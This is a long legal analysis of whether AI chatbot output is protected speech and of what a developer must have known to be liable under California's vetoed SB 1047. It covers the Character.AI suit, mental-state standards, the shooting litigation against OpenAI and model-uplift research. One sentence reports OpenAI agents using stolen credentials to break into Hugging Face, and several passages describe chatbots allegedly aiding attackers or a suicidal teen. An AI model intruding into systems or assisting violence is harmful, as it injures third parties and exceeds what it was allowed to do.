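In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, addressed whether a model's output is speech. AP (2025) reported that Megan Garcia was suing the company behind Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots had pushed her teenage son, Sewell Setzer III, to suicide. The company asked Conway to dismiss the suit, arguing that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive the chatbots' output.

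Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights. The Supreme Court had let a beer vendor challenge a law on behalf of the young men to whom she could not sell, and Conway thought that Character Technologies was in a similar position. But the company still had to show that the output was speech. It had mostly compared its chatbots with video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects. Conway wrote that the question was how a chatbot resembled these media, and that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind a chatbot.)

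Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett reasoned that an algorithm that removes posts taking a particular position carries out its owner's expressive choice. She then asked whether the same would be true if the owner told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and left the tool to decide what was hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like this second example, so she was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech at that stage of the case.

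Conway left open whether the output was speech, and the company could argue the point again once there was evidence. FIRE objected that Barrett had written only for herself and had said only that the First Amendment implications "might" be different. FIRE also cited *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, decided in Illinois a month earlier in a suit over addictive games. The court there held that the First Amendment applied because human developers had built the algorithms and intended the words and images they generated. That reasoning fits a game better than a chatbot, whose developers do not know in advance what it will write.

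The law professor Eric Goldman argued more bluntly in a blog post, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the judge should have asked whose speech they were. He also noted that the company had relied on its users' rights and had avoided saying whether it published the chatbot's words itself. This choice lets a company deny being the publisher if it is sued for defamation, but Goldman thought it gave up some of the company's strongest First Amendment arguments.

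Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately, and FIRE filed its brief in support, according to the group's page on *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* The parties settled before an appeals court ruled. Conway's order is one trial judge's opinion, so other courts may follow or ignore it. Setzer harmed himself, and the conversations his mother complained of were not technical advice. In the litigation over the Florida State University shooting, by contrast, a widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan his attack, according to Law360.

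### Explaining, coding and acting

These arguments do not apply equally to everything a model can do. Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, argues in *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) that AI output is speech, not conduct. His argument is most persuasive when a model explains something. The user reads the answer, thinks about it and may learn from it, as from a book. A court also has to read the answer to judge whether it was dangerous.

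A model's explanations are also the hardest case for the argument that the bill deserved only intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government's aim to be unrelated to suppressing expression. Salib relied on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let a city restrict where adult cinemas could open because the city was concerned about neighborhood crime, not the films. A safety law, he argued, is likewise concerned with deaths, not ideas. But the city's theory did not depend on anyone learning from the films, whereas a model's explanation is dangerous only because the user learns from it. The Court reasoned similarly in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* when it refused to treat the terrorism law as a rule about conduct, because whether the Project broke the law depended on what it told the groups. California would have had to persuade a court that this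 reasoning does not apply when no human is speaking.

Working code has a weaker claim to protection. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped a hackers' magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech, but applied intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted what the program did when run. A year earlier, in *CFTC v. Vartuli*, the same court considered software that gave currency traders buy and sell signals. The sellers had told customers to follow the signals without using their own judgment. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect signals used in this way, even though they consisted of words, because they were meant to trigger trades mechanically.

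A user who asks a model for software to break into a water company, and runs it without reading it, is in much the same position as those traders. SB 1047 would have had a good chance of surviving there, because the danger comes from what the program does to the water company's computers, whether or not the user understands it. Other cases are less clear, since security engineers also study attack software to repair the weaknesses it exploits, and a model usually supplies commentary along with the code. A court could treat the commentary as an explanation and the program as a tool, though a jury might struggle to decide which made the attack possible.

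When an agent carries out an attack, there is hardly any speech to protect. The agent sends commands to computers, and the court in *Corley* said that a programmer's communication to a computer is never protected. The right to listen does not help either, because the owner of the invaded network has not asked to receive anything. The developer may have made expressive choices when it trained the model, but the First Amendment does not protect an attack because the tool used in it was made expressively.

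In 2024 this could still seem remote. Since then, OpenAI's agents have used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face. That attack fell far short of a critical harm under SB 1047, but an attack of the kind the bill described would also begin with an agent getting into someone else's systems.

Agents also act through words, which can raise the speech question again. If an agent sent an employee a false message to obtain a password, a defense based on speech would probably fail, because fraud is punishable when humans commit it. Political messages are harder. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* describes a hypothetical inventor who gives an agent the single goal of defeating politicians who want to regulate AI, and leaves it to write and post thousands of attack messages. No human would have chosen the words, but a ban would limit what voters could read about an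 election. SB 1047 would not have covered such a campaign unless it somehow caused a catastrophe.

A real attack could easily involve all of these kinds of help. A model might explain how a utility's control system works, write a program to take it over, and then run the program itself. SB 1047 did not require the Attorney General to rely on every contribution the model had made, so the state could have based its case on the program and the intrusion and left out the explanation.

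## What a developer must have known or intended

Even if a court treated a model's explanations as protected speech, the state could still punish people who use speech to help criminals. The suit over Paladin Press's murder manual survived because the publisher conceded, for that stage of the case, that it meant to help murderers. SB 1047 required no such intent. In a case about a chatbot's answers, whether a court upheld the bill would have depended heavily on whether carelessness is enough for liability when the help consists of information.

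### Five versions of one attack

American law has five main standards for a defendant's mental state, meaning what the defendant intended, knew or ignored. To see how they differ, suppose a company offers a chatbot to the public, and over several weeks a small group asks it for help with a biological weapon. The chatbot gives detailed answers that the group could not have found elsewhere, and the group uses the weapon to kill several hundred people. Whether the company is liable depends on the standard and on what happened inside the company before the attack.

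| Standard | What the plaintiff must prove | Facts that would make the company liable |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The defendant wanted the crime to happen | It designed and sold the chatbot to help people make weapons |
| Knowledge | The defendant knew what the criminal planned, or was practically certain of the result | Its staff read the group's conversations, understood the plan and let the chatbot keep answering |
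| Recklessness | The defendant was aware of a substantial and unjustified risk and ignored it | Its tests showed that the chatbot could guide a beginner, and it released the chatbot without safeguards |
| Negligence | The defendant failed to take sensible precautions, whether or not it noticed the risk | It sincerely believed the chatbot was harmless because its tests were too poor to reveal the danger |
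| Strict liability | The defendant's product or activity caused the harm | It tested and guarded the chatbot as well as anyone could have |

A plaintiff who can prove recklessness will also win under a rule that requires only negligence. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care was a negligence standard, so the state could have sued on any of these facts except the last. However, the bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk came closer to strict liability.

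According to the text in AGORA, an outside auditor would have been liable for breaking most of the auditing rules only if it acted "intentionally or with reckless disregard", so carelessness would not have been enough. The bill contained no such protection for the developers being audited.

### Booksellers, libel and threats

The Supreme Court rejected strict liability for booksellers in *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made it a crime for a bookseller to stock an obscene book, even if he did not know what was in it. Justice William Brennan reasoned that a bookseller facing this rule would sell only books he had inspected, so the public would lose lawful books along with obscene ones. He accepted that a state may hold food sellers strictly liable, but wrote that freedom of speech and of the press barred a similar rule for booksellers. This weakens the argument that a model is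 a product like any other, at least when the danger lies in the content of its output.

In *Smith*, Brennan declined to decide what mental state would be enough to convict a bookseller. He also left open whether a state could require a bookseller to investigate further, or to explain why he had not. SB 1047 largely imposed a duty to investigate. Opponents can therefore cite *Smith* against punishing a careful developer for its model's speech, but the decision doesn't settle whether a state may punish a careless one.

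Libel law sometimes requires only negligence. Public officials must prove that a newspaper knew its statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Court let states allow private people to recover compensation by proving negligence, but still required proof of knowledge or recklessness for punitive damages. By analogy, California would have had a better chance of recovering damages for an attack than of collecting SB 1047's civil penalty, which depended on the cost of training the model rather than the size of anyone's injury.

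The analogy with libel has a serious weakness. The Supreme Court allowed liability for negligence in *Gertz* partly because it saw no constitutional value in false statements of fact, but instructions for a weapon are dangerous because they are accurate. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a newspaper printed a rape victim's full name, which its reporter had copied from a police report. Florida law treated the publication as automatically negligent, and the Court threw out the damages partly because this rule gave a true statement less protection than a libel.

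*Hyde v. City of Columbia* (1982) gives some support to the other side. A newspaper had published a crime witness's name while the criminal was still free, and a Missouri appeals court reasoned that she could sue for negligence, as a private victim of libel could. *Hyde* is unusually close to SB 1047 because the newspaper had given a criminal true information that he could use against her. But *Hyde* is a state court decision, it came before *Florida Star*, and the newspaper had identified a particular person whom the information endangered.

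The most recent major decision is the US Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages, some of them frightening, to a singer he had never met. Colorado's courts asked only whether a reasonable person would have seen them as threats. Justice Elena Kagan held that the state also had to show that Counterman had some awareness of how threatening his messages were, with recklessness as the minimum. According to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, she reasoned that requiring proof of a mental state makes it harder to convict some people who deserve it but makes others less afraid to say lawful things.

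Opponents of SB 1047 have a strong argument from *Counterman*. Threats have no constitutional protection, yet the state must prove recklessness to punish them. It would be strange if the state could punish a company for accurate technical explanations without proving at least that much. Kagan also noted that the Court requires a more culpable mental state than recklessness for incitement, because incitement is close to political argument.

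Defenders can reply that *Counterman* was a criminal case, and that Justice Amy Coney Barrett pointed out in dissent that private people can already win libel suits by proving negligence. The comparison between Counterman and a developer is also imperfect. Counterman knew what he had written, and the only question was whether he understood how it would sound. A developer usually has not seen the harmful answer, so a court could ask only what the developer understood about the model's abilities.

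### The federal law on teaching weapon-making

Congress considered a similar problem after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to teach people to make explosives, or to distribute information on how to make them, if the person "intends or knows" that someone will probably use that information for a crime. Congress dropped the proposal from an antiterrorism law and asked the Justice Department to study the matter first.

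The US Department of Justice (1997) supported a new law but concluded that Feinstein's wording covered too much. Encyclopedia publishers, the military and makers of explosives can all foresee that some unknown reader will misuse what they publish, but the department wrote that "the First Amendment would not permit culpability on that basis". It applied the same principle to civil suits, citing the cases in which judges had refused to hold publishers and broadcasters liable for foreseeable harm. Since negligence depends heavily on what a person should have foreseen, this is probably the clearest official statement against the approach that SB 1047 later took.

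The department thought liability would survive for people who distribute the information in order to help criminals, and for people who give it to a particular person knowing that this person intends to commit a crime. The second rule burdens much less lawful speech than one that makes publishers liable because some unknown reader might turn violent, because a publisher can refuse to serve a customer it knows is planning a crime and keep selling to everyone else. A publisher liable for unknown readers could protect itself only by publishing nothing.

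The department also considered a standard closer to negligence. The 1996 antiterrorism law had already made it a crime to transfer explosives to someone with "reasonable cause to believe" that they would be used in a violent crime. The department thought the same standard might be valid for information if the recipient had openly announced a criminal plan. But it preferred to require actual knowledge, because publishers might stop publishing if they suspected that someone in their audience was dangerous. Its proposal would have made it easier to convict a person for handing over explosives than for explaining how to make them, whereas SB 1047 applied one standard of care to both kinds of help.

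In 1999, Congress enacted a law close to the department's proposal, section 842(p) of the federal criminal code. It covers explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction, so its subject overlaps with SB 1047's clause on weapons. In the example of the biological attack, federal prosecutors could use it if the company had wanted to help such groups or its staff had known of the group's plan, but not if the company had merely tested its chatbot badly.

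The Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Arthur* (2025) is one of the few decisions on the part of the law that requires only knowledge. Christopher Arthur ran a business in North Carolina that taught customers to defend themselves against a tyrannical government. An FBI informant told Arthur that federal agents had been to the informant's house and that he wanted to be ready when they returned. Arthur spent three hours teaching him to fortify the house, partly with explosives. A jury convicted Arthur, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison for the teaching and for possessing illegal weapons.

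Arthur argued on appeal that the law was invalid because it punished too much protected speech. The Fourth Circuit rejected the argument by two votes to one. Judge Steven Agee compared Arthur's lessons to handing the informant explosives. An accomplice normally has to share the criminal's purpose, while this law requires only that the teacher know of it. Agee called this "a distinction without a difference" for the First Amendment. He added that the law would not cover someone who published information widely and learned only later that a reader planned to misuse it.

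The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fourth Circuit (2-1) Upholds Ban* (2025) reprints an example from Judge Roger Gregory's dissent, in which a university professor who is about to lecture on the physics of combustion receives a letter from someone with malicious plans. Gregory thought prosecutors could charge the professor for giving the lecture anyway. He also warned that juries may infer knowledge from a deliberate failure to investigate, and argued that the law should require a criminal purpose.

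Both sides of this disagreement are bad for SB 1047. The judges disagreed about whether knowing a particular listener's plans was enough, and the majority upheld the law before them largely because it required that knowledge. SB 1047 would have penalized companies that did not know who was asking. The bill's defenders can use only one part of Agee's opinion, his statement that the main limit on the exception for speech integral to crime is whether the speech was truly integral to the crime. In the example, the group could not have made its weapon without the chatbot's answers.

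### Platforms, gun makers and an internet provider

The Supreme Court has recently decided three cases about companies whose services or products helped wrongdoers, and the companies won all three. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies had aided the group by letting its members use their platforms and by recommending its posts. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for a unanimous Court that an accomplice must consciously and culpably take part in the wrong. The companies knew that the Islamic State used their platforms, but the family had not connected the companies closely enough to the attack.

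In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued American gun makers, accusing them of arming its drug cartels. A federal law bars most such suits, but Mexico relied on an exception for companies that aid and abet illegal sales. It alleged that the makers knew some dealers were selling to traffickers and kept supplying them. Kagan, again for a unanimous Court, held that these allegations showed indifference at most, while an accomplice must want the crime to succeed and do something to help it.

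*Cox v. Sony* went further because the defendant had received specific warnings. Music companies had sent Cox Communications, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices that its subscribers were copying songs illegally. Cox kept many of those subscribers, and a jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox on 25 March 2026. According to Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook*, the Court held that a provider is liable for its customers' illegal copying only if it intended them to use the service for that purpose, and that knowing about the copying is not enough. A plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged illegal copying or offered a service "tailored" to it.

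Thomas wrote the opinion for seven justices. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was too narrow, according to Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn’t Enough* (2026). The American Intellectual Property Law Association's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) reports that she thought other forms of liability for helping infringers should survive, as the association had argued in its brief.

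A general-purpose chatbot resembles Cox's service because it has many lawful uses and its maker does not promote the unlawful ones. If SB 1047 had simply made developers liable as accomplices, these three decisions would have been a serious obstacle. But in them the Court interpreted a terrorism statute, an exception in a gun statute and copyright law, and did not decide what the Constitution allows a legislature to do. California could have set a lower standard than Congress did. A chatbot also differs from Cox's service because it writes the answers itself, while an internet provider only carries its customers' data.

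*Taamneh* helps the bill's defenders in one way. Thomas explained that courts rarely hold people liable for failing to act unless they had a duty to act, and he found no duty that required the platforms to remove such users. He allowed that such a duty might exist in other situations, and SB 1047 would have created one. But he also wrote that a duty would not have made the platforms' inaction knowing and substantial help. Defenders therefore have to choose how to describe the bill. Calling it liability for breaching a duty of care explains why it required no guilty knowledge. If they instead call it liability for aiding a crime, they gain support from *Rice v. Paladin* but have to explain why the bill omitted the mental state required of accomplices.

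### Volokh's doubts about mental states

Most of these authorities assume that a speaker's state of mind matters, but the law professor Leslie Kendrick has asked why it should. Kendrick (2016) observes that courts often decide whether speech is protected by looking at what the speaker knew or wanted, even though this may be unrelated to how much harm the speech does. Instructions for a weapon are equally dangerous whether their author is malicious, careless or curious.

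In *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, a 2005 law review article, Volokh rejected the usual mental-state tests for information published to a wide audience. He thought a test of knowledge or recklessness would cover far too much speech. The publisher of a chemistry reference book that discusses explosives probably knows that a few readers will misuse it, and certainly knows once the police report finding a copy in a bomb-maker's apartment. If this knowledge were enough for liability, the state could ban the book.

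Volokh compared the publisher to a company that makes alcohol. A shop breaks the law if it sells alcohol to a customer it knows is a minor, but a manufacturer can legally supply a college town even if it is quite sure that minors will drink some of its alcohol. Volokh argued that when a speaker cannot separate good users from bad ones, information with both good and bad uses deserves at least as much protection as the manufacturer gets.

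An AI company that runs a chatbot on its own computers has some control, like the shop, over who gets what, while one that lets the public download its model is more like the manufacturer. A court using Volokh's comparison would probably accept SB 1047's duty more readily for a company that keeps this control.

Volokh also rejected a purpose test, the standard that the Justice Department and the Fourth Circuit had favored for publishers like Paladin. He thought that juries would have to guess at publishers' motives, and that speakers with innocent motives would still worry about a wrong guess. A purpose test also could not reach people who put copies of *Hit Man* online after the lawsuit only to fight censorship.

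He proposed three exceptions to the First Amendment for speech that substantially helps criminals:

- speech to a few people whom the speaker knows are likely to use it for a crime;
- speech with almost no lawful use, such as a list of other people's computer passwords;
- speech that helps people cause extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack.

The last exception is the most useful to SB 1047's defenders, because it depends mainly on how much harm the speech could cause, and the bill covered only catastrophes. But Volokh endorsed it "somewhat" tentatively, since it would certainly suppress some valuable speech and could lead to broader restrictions. In a footnote, he described it as an exception for *knowing* publication, so it would not cover a developer that had tested its model carelessly and did not realize what the model could do. The Supreme Court has never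 adopted the exception, and became less likely to do so after refusing to create new categories of unprotected speech in *United States v. Stevens*.

Volokh also disagreed with the idea that civil liability is a mild alternative to punishment. A company that must pay for all the harm its information does, but is not paid for all the good it does, will publish too little. This argument is weaker for AI companies than for the publishers he had in mind, because AI companies charge many of their users. Still, a researcher's discovery can be worth far more to the public than she paid for her subscription.

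### What the defenders can answer

Liability under product-safety law does not depend on what a manufacturer intended, and defenders of SB 1047 can add that the same is true for other dangerous activities. A surgeon or a truck driver can be liable for carelessness alone, and many courts impose strict liability for blasting with explosives.

The comparison to careless driving is weaker for a model's explanations, because driving doesn't communicate information. The Justice Department accepted a low standard of knowledge or intent for people who hand over explosives but asked for a higher one for people who teach others how to make them.

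A second answer is that the bill would have judged a developer on whether its safeguards were reasonable, without making it responsible for every bad output. In *Smith*, a Los Angeles bookseller could break the law however thoroughly he searched his shelves. Under SB 1047's duty of care, a developer that had tested well, followed a sound protocol and still missed something would have had a good defense. That would have left room for honest mistakes, which is part of what the Supreme Court wanted to protect by requiring a mental state in *Counterman*. But the developer would have had to persuade a judge or jury after a catastrophe, when its decisions would look worse than they did at the time.

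The defenders' best answer is that a developer that has measured a dangerous ability in its model knows something a publisher does not. The bill would have required an assessment before release and a yearly statement, signed by a senior executive, describing "the nature and magnitude" of the harms the model might cause and the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them. A developer that recorded a serious danger in these documents and released the model without adequate safeguards would have known of the risk and ignored it, which is recklessness, the minimum standard in *Counterman*.

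Such a developer would still lack the knowledge that section 842(p) requires, because it would know what the model could do for a criminal without knowing of any particular criminal, much as the gun makers knew that some dealers sold to traffickers. The measurements would help the state prove that a company was reckless, but not that it was an accomplice.

They also would not help the state against a company that tested badly and believed its model was safe. This is where the choice between recklessness and negligence matters most. If liability required awareness of the danger, a company could reduce its legal risk by testing less. Courts partly prevent this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a company that uses a cheap and inadequate test isn't deliberately avoiding the truth. A negligence standard gives it a reason to test more carefully. That is a good policy argument for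 the bill, but a court applying strict scrutiny could answer that California had a narrower option. It could require the tests and punish companies for failing to do them, without making them liable for what a user did with the answers.

According to AGORA, the bill stated that if a court found one application of the law invalid, the rest would remain in force. A judge could therefore have stopped the state from penalizing a negligent developer for a model's explanations while still allowing a suit against a reckless one.

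### Shootings in Florida and British Columbia

Since the veto, two shootings have led to disputes about what an AI company knew. Neither fits SB 1047's definition of critical harm well, because the bill did not list guns among its weapons and its supporters had far higher death tolls in mind. But the plaintiffs and prosecutors have had to choose among the same standards for knowledge or intent, and no jury has yet decided whether their evidence meets any of them.

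In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. On 21 April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI. He said the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT for advice about weapons and about when the campus would be busiest, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). Uthmeier argues that ChatGPT did what an accomplice does. Florida law treats anyone who "aids, abets or counsels" a crime as if they had committed it, and Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* quotes Uthmeier as saying that a person who had given the same answers would face a murder charge. He acknowledged that investigating a language model for a crime was "uncharted territory".

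The theory does not explain who had the required mental state. A human adviser is guilty in Florida only if he intends the crime to happen. ChatGPT is not a person, so prosecutors would normally have to show that someone at OpenAI had the required mental state. They seem to be looking for evidence of what the company understood. Fortune (2026) reports that they subpoenaed its policies and training materials on threats to harm others, and its policies on reporting crimes. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Kate Waters, called the shooting a tragedy but said the company was not responsible. In the civil suits over the same shooting, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman was planning.

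Uthmeier then filed a civil suit against OpenAI on 1 June (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). In September he called for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes (WFSU, 2026, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*), which suggests he may doubt that existing accomplice law is enough. Later that month he asked a judge to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models until it added safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). Such an order would go further than SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, which did not cover training them.

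The evidence of OpenAI's knowledge is stronger in the British Columbia case. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people at her home and a school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her account the previous June. The victims' law firm, Edelson (2026), says that the company's automated monitoring had flagged the account, and Michigan Public (2026) gives the reason as "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI considered telling the police but did not. Fortune (2026) reports that after the attack, OpenAI told them she had evaded the ban with a second account.

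In March, the parents of a girl whom Van Rootselaar had critically wounded sued OpenAI in British Columbia, alleging that the company had "specific knowledge" that Van Rootselaar was using ChatGPT to plan a mass attack. In April, seven victims or their families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco for negligence, wrongful death, product liability and aiding and abetting. Thirty people who were present at the shooting, including students and teachers, filed similar complaints in September, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The province then sued in California as well, claiming that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026).

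OpenAI says it saw no evidence of an imminent attack, Digital Journal reports. This defense answers the claim of aiding and abetting better than the claim of negligence. If nobody at the company believed that an attack was coming, it did not knowingly help with one. But a jury could still find that a sensible company would have called the police after finding messages about planning gun violence. In a letter that WFTV quotes, Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", though an apology is not an admission that the company had a legal duty to do so. The chat history would show more clearly what OpenAI's staff could have seen, but British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says the company has refused to share it with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

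*Taamneh* and *Cox* will make the aiding claims difficult to win even if the plaintiffs prove what OpenAI knew. The company closed the account, which is evidence that it did not want a crime to succeed. *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) is a better precedent for the negligence claims. In that case, a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The plaintiffs will have to persuade a court that a chatbot company has a comparable relationship with its users, and that it owed a duty to people the user may not have named.

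A duty to call the police also avoids much of the First Amendment problem, because OpenAI could have met it without changing or withholding any of ChatGPT's answers. SB 1047's 72-hour reporting rule was a limited duty of this kind. It applied once a developer knew enough to form a "reasonable belief" that a safety incident had happened. It covered only incidents that increased the risk of a catastrophe, so it normally would not have required a developer to report a planned school shooting.

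## Which information the critical-harm test left out

SB 1047's supporters could answer the free-speech objection by saying that the bill left ordinary information alone. This answer did not depend on what a company knew or on whether a model's output was anyone's speech. A developer had to guard against "critical harm", and the bill's definition of that term excluded harm from information that people could reasonably get elsewhere. On this view, a model could repeat a textbook without creating any risk for its developer.

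How far that is true depends on the phrases "materially enabled", "precise instructions" and "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person", none of which the legislature defined.

### How much help was enough

The phrase "materially enabled" set the minimum amount of help for every kind of critical harm. The supporter whose forum post prompted the argument about the video teacher tried to quantify that minimum, after checking the legal terms with a law professor whom one of the bill's sponsors had recommended. The supporter wrote that a model's help would not count if it gave a terrorist the same advice as a search engine. Better information that halved the cost of a biological weapon probably would not count either, because a determined attacker would pay double. Information that cut the cost a hundredfold probably would count, and so would advice that an attacker could not get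 from any human expert because the experts all had moral scruples.

California courts might have required less. In ordinary injury cases they ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), an asbestos case, the state supreme court required only a contribution that was more than "negligible or theoretical". Usually the plaintiff must also show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. For that requirement, the attackers' budget matters more than the proportion by which the model cut their costs. If a model halved the price of an attack, it would make the difference only for a group that could afford half the original price but not all of it. A jury would have had to work out what particular attackers could have done without the model.

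A judge might instead have read "materially" to require more than the ordinary rule. The word seems to have entered the bill after June 2024, and judges usually assume that a legislature adds a word for a reason. But the drafters did not use it consistently. The copy of the bill in AGORA required developers to test for an unreasonable risk of "causing or enabling" a critical harm, without "materially". The omission probably made no difference, since a harm was critical only if a model had caused or materially enabled it.

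### The phishing email

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who criticized the bill, asked whether a model's developer could be liable if an attacker used the model only to polish a phishing email. In his example, the email tricks an employee into giving up a password, which the attacker then uses to do enormous damage to critical infrastructure.

The final text probably did not cover a model that drafted an email for an attacker. The cyberattack clause covered a model that conducted an attack or gave "precise instructions" for conducting one. An email contains no such instructions, and a model that drafts one for a person to send has not conducted an attack. The help would also have been slight, because the attacker could have written the email himself or used almost any other model. Ball's worry was more justified under the June version, which seems to have covered any sufficiently damaging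 attack on infrastructure that a model had enabled.

The Attorney General could still have tried the bill's catch-all clause, which covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity and did not mention instructions. A court would probably have rejected that argument, because accepting it would have made the limits in the cyberattack clause pointless. The public-information exclusion would have helped the developer less than it first appears, because it covered only information that people could get elsewhere. Nobody could have found this particular email elsewhere, even if anyone could have written one like it.

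Whether the test covered an attack depended partly on how much the model did. An agent that chose the employees, sent the emails and used the passwords would have conducted the attack. A model that told the attacker whom to target and what to do once inside would have given something close to precise instructions, even if any computer security course teaches the same steps. The developer would then have needed the exclusion for publicly available information to keep the attack outside the test.

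The weapons clause did not contain the word "precise", so a fairly general explanation could have counted if it had materially helped someone cause mass casualties. For weapons, the bill therefore relied mainly on the exclusion to separate ordinary information from dangerous help.

### Finding information and understanding it

The critic who invented the video teacher replied that the exclusion was narrower than supporters claimed, because it covered only information an "ordinary person" could reasonably get. In injury law, the critic observed, the ordinary person seems to know little beyond everyday facts, such as that ice makes roads slippery. Much that engineers consider basic might therefore fall outside the exclusion, and a developer could be liable because its model had explained published science unusually well.

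One defender of the bill accepted part of this. If an attacker could not use a published method because he did not understand its jargon, and a model translated it for him, a court could not rule out that the model had helped materially. The court would then have to ask whether he could have managed without the model. If he could have cheaply hired an unscrupulous expert, the translation probably would not count.

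The commenter who compared a model to a private tutor read the exclusion more generously, as covering information an ordinary person could access even if that person did not already know it. This is the better reading of the words. But the phrase "by an ordinary person" must have had some effect, since the August amendments added it to an exclusion that already covered publicly accessible information. It probably removed from the exclusion material that is public only in a technical sense, such as papers in specialist archives that a layperson would not know how to find. Finding information is hard to separate from understanding it here, because someone who has never heard of a technique cannot search for it by name.

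Neither reading settles what happens when a model combines many harmless public facts into a dangerous whole. The federal government faced this problem in 1979, when it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had no access to classified documents and had relied on public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication anyway, finding that some of the article's concepts were not in the public realm. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed a letter containing similar information. Warren had treated a synthesis of mostly public material as new, but it was no longer new once the letter was published. SB 1047 would have left judges to decide whether a model's synthesis of public facts also counted as new.

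The exclusion would have helped California defend the bill under the First Amendment. A state has little reason to punish someone for revealing what everyone can already find, and a law that exempts such information is more narrowly tailored. In *Florida Star*, the newspaper won partly because the police had made the victim's name available. But information outside the exclusion could still have been protected, since a clear explanation or a new discovery has at least as much constitutional value as a fact in an old textbook.

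### How smaller models would have widened the exclusion

The exclusion depended on whether people could get the information in a model's output from "sources other than a covered model or covered model derivative", according to AGORA's copy of the bill. Those sources included websites, libraries and any AI model below the bill's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million.

In 2024, this seemed minor because people generally expected the most dangerous abilities to appear first in the largest models. That expectation has not held up well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier.

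SB 1047 would generally have imposed no duties on the developer of such a model, so the bill might not have covered some of the most capable models in use today.

Those same models would also have widened the exclusion for companies the bill did cover. If a model just below the threshold would explain a laboratory method to anyone who asked, an ordinary person could get the explanation from another source, and the developer of a larger model would not be responsible for harm from the same explanation. The commenter who made the tutor comparison argued in 2024 that smaller models already made nearly all existing information available to ordinary people. To fall outside the exclusion, a covered model would almost have to do original intellectual work. This is a strong reply to the critic's worry about clear explanations, since small models can explain things clearly too.

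This exclusion has a strange result as a safety rule, because one careless company with a model below the threshold could have weakened the duties of every company above it. Another participant in the discussion suggested, perhaps not entirely seriously, that people respond to the bill by publishing all kinds of useful science clearly enough for any ordinary person to understand.

The word "reasonably" would have limited this effect. A small model that discusses weapons only when tricked is probably not a reasonable source for an ordinary person. The case is harder when someone has already removed a downloadable model's refusals and posted the result. Because of the apparent drafting error about fine-tuned copies, a copy of a company's own model, cheaply stripped of its refusals, could even have served as the "other source" that excused the company. A court would surely have tried to avoid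 this result, perhaps by treating the copy as the original covered model.

The bill also set no date for the comparison. A developer had to assess its model before release, but an attack might come two years later, when smaller models would provide far more information. If the comparison were made at that later date, help that was unique at release might no longer have counted.

### What trials of model assistance measured

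"Uplift" is researchers' term for the help a model gives beyond what a person could get from other sources. Measurements of uplift are the best evidence of how much information the exclusion would have left for the bill to cover.

There was little evidence when the legislature voted. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024), OpenAI gave 50 biology experts and 50 students questions about the steps in making a biological threat. Some had only the internet, while others also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

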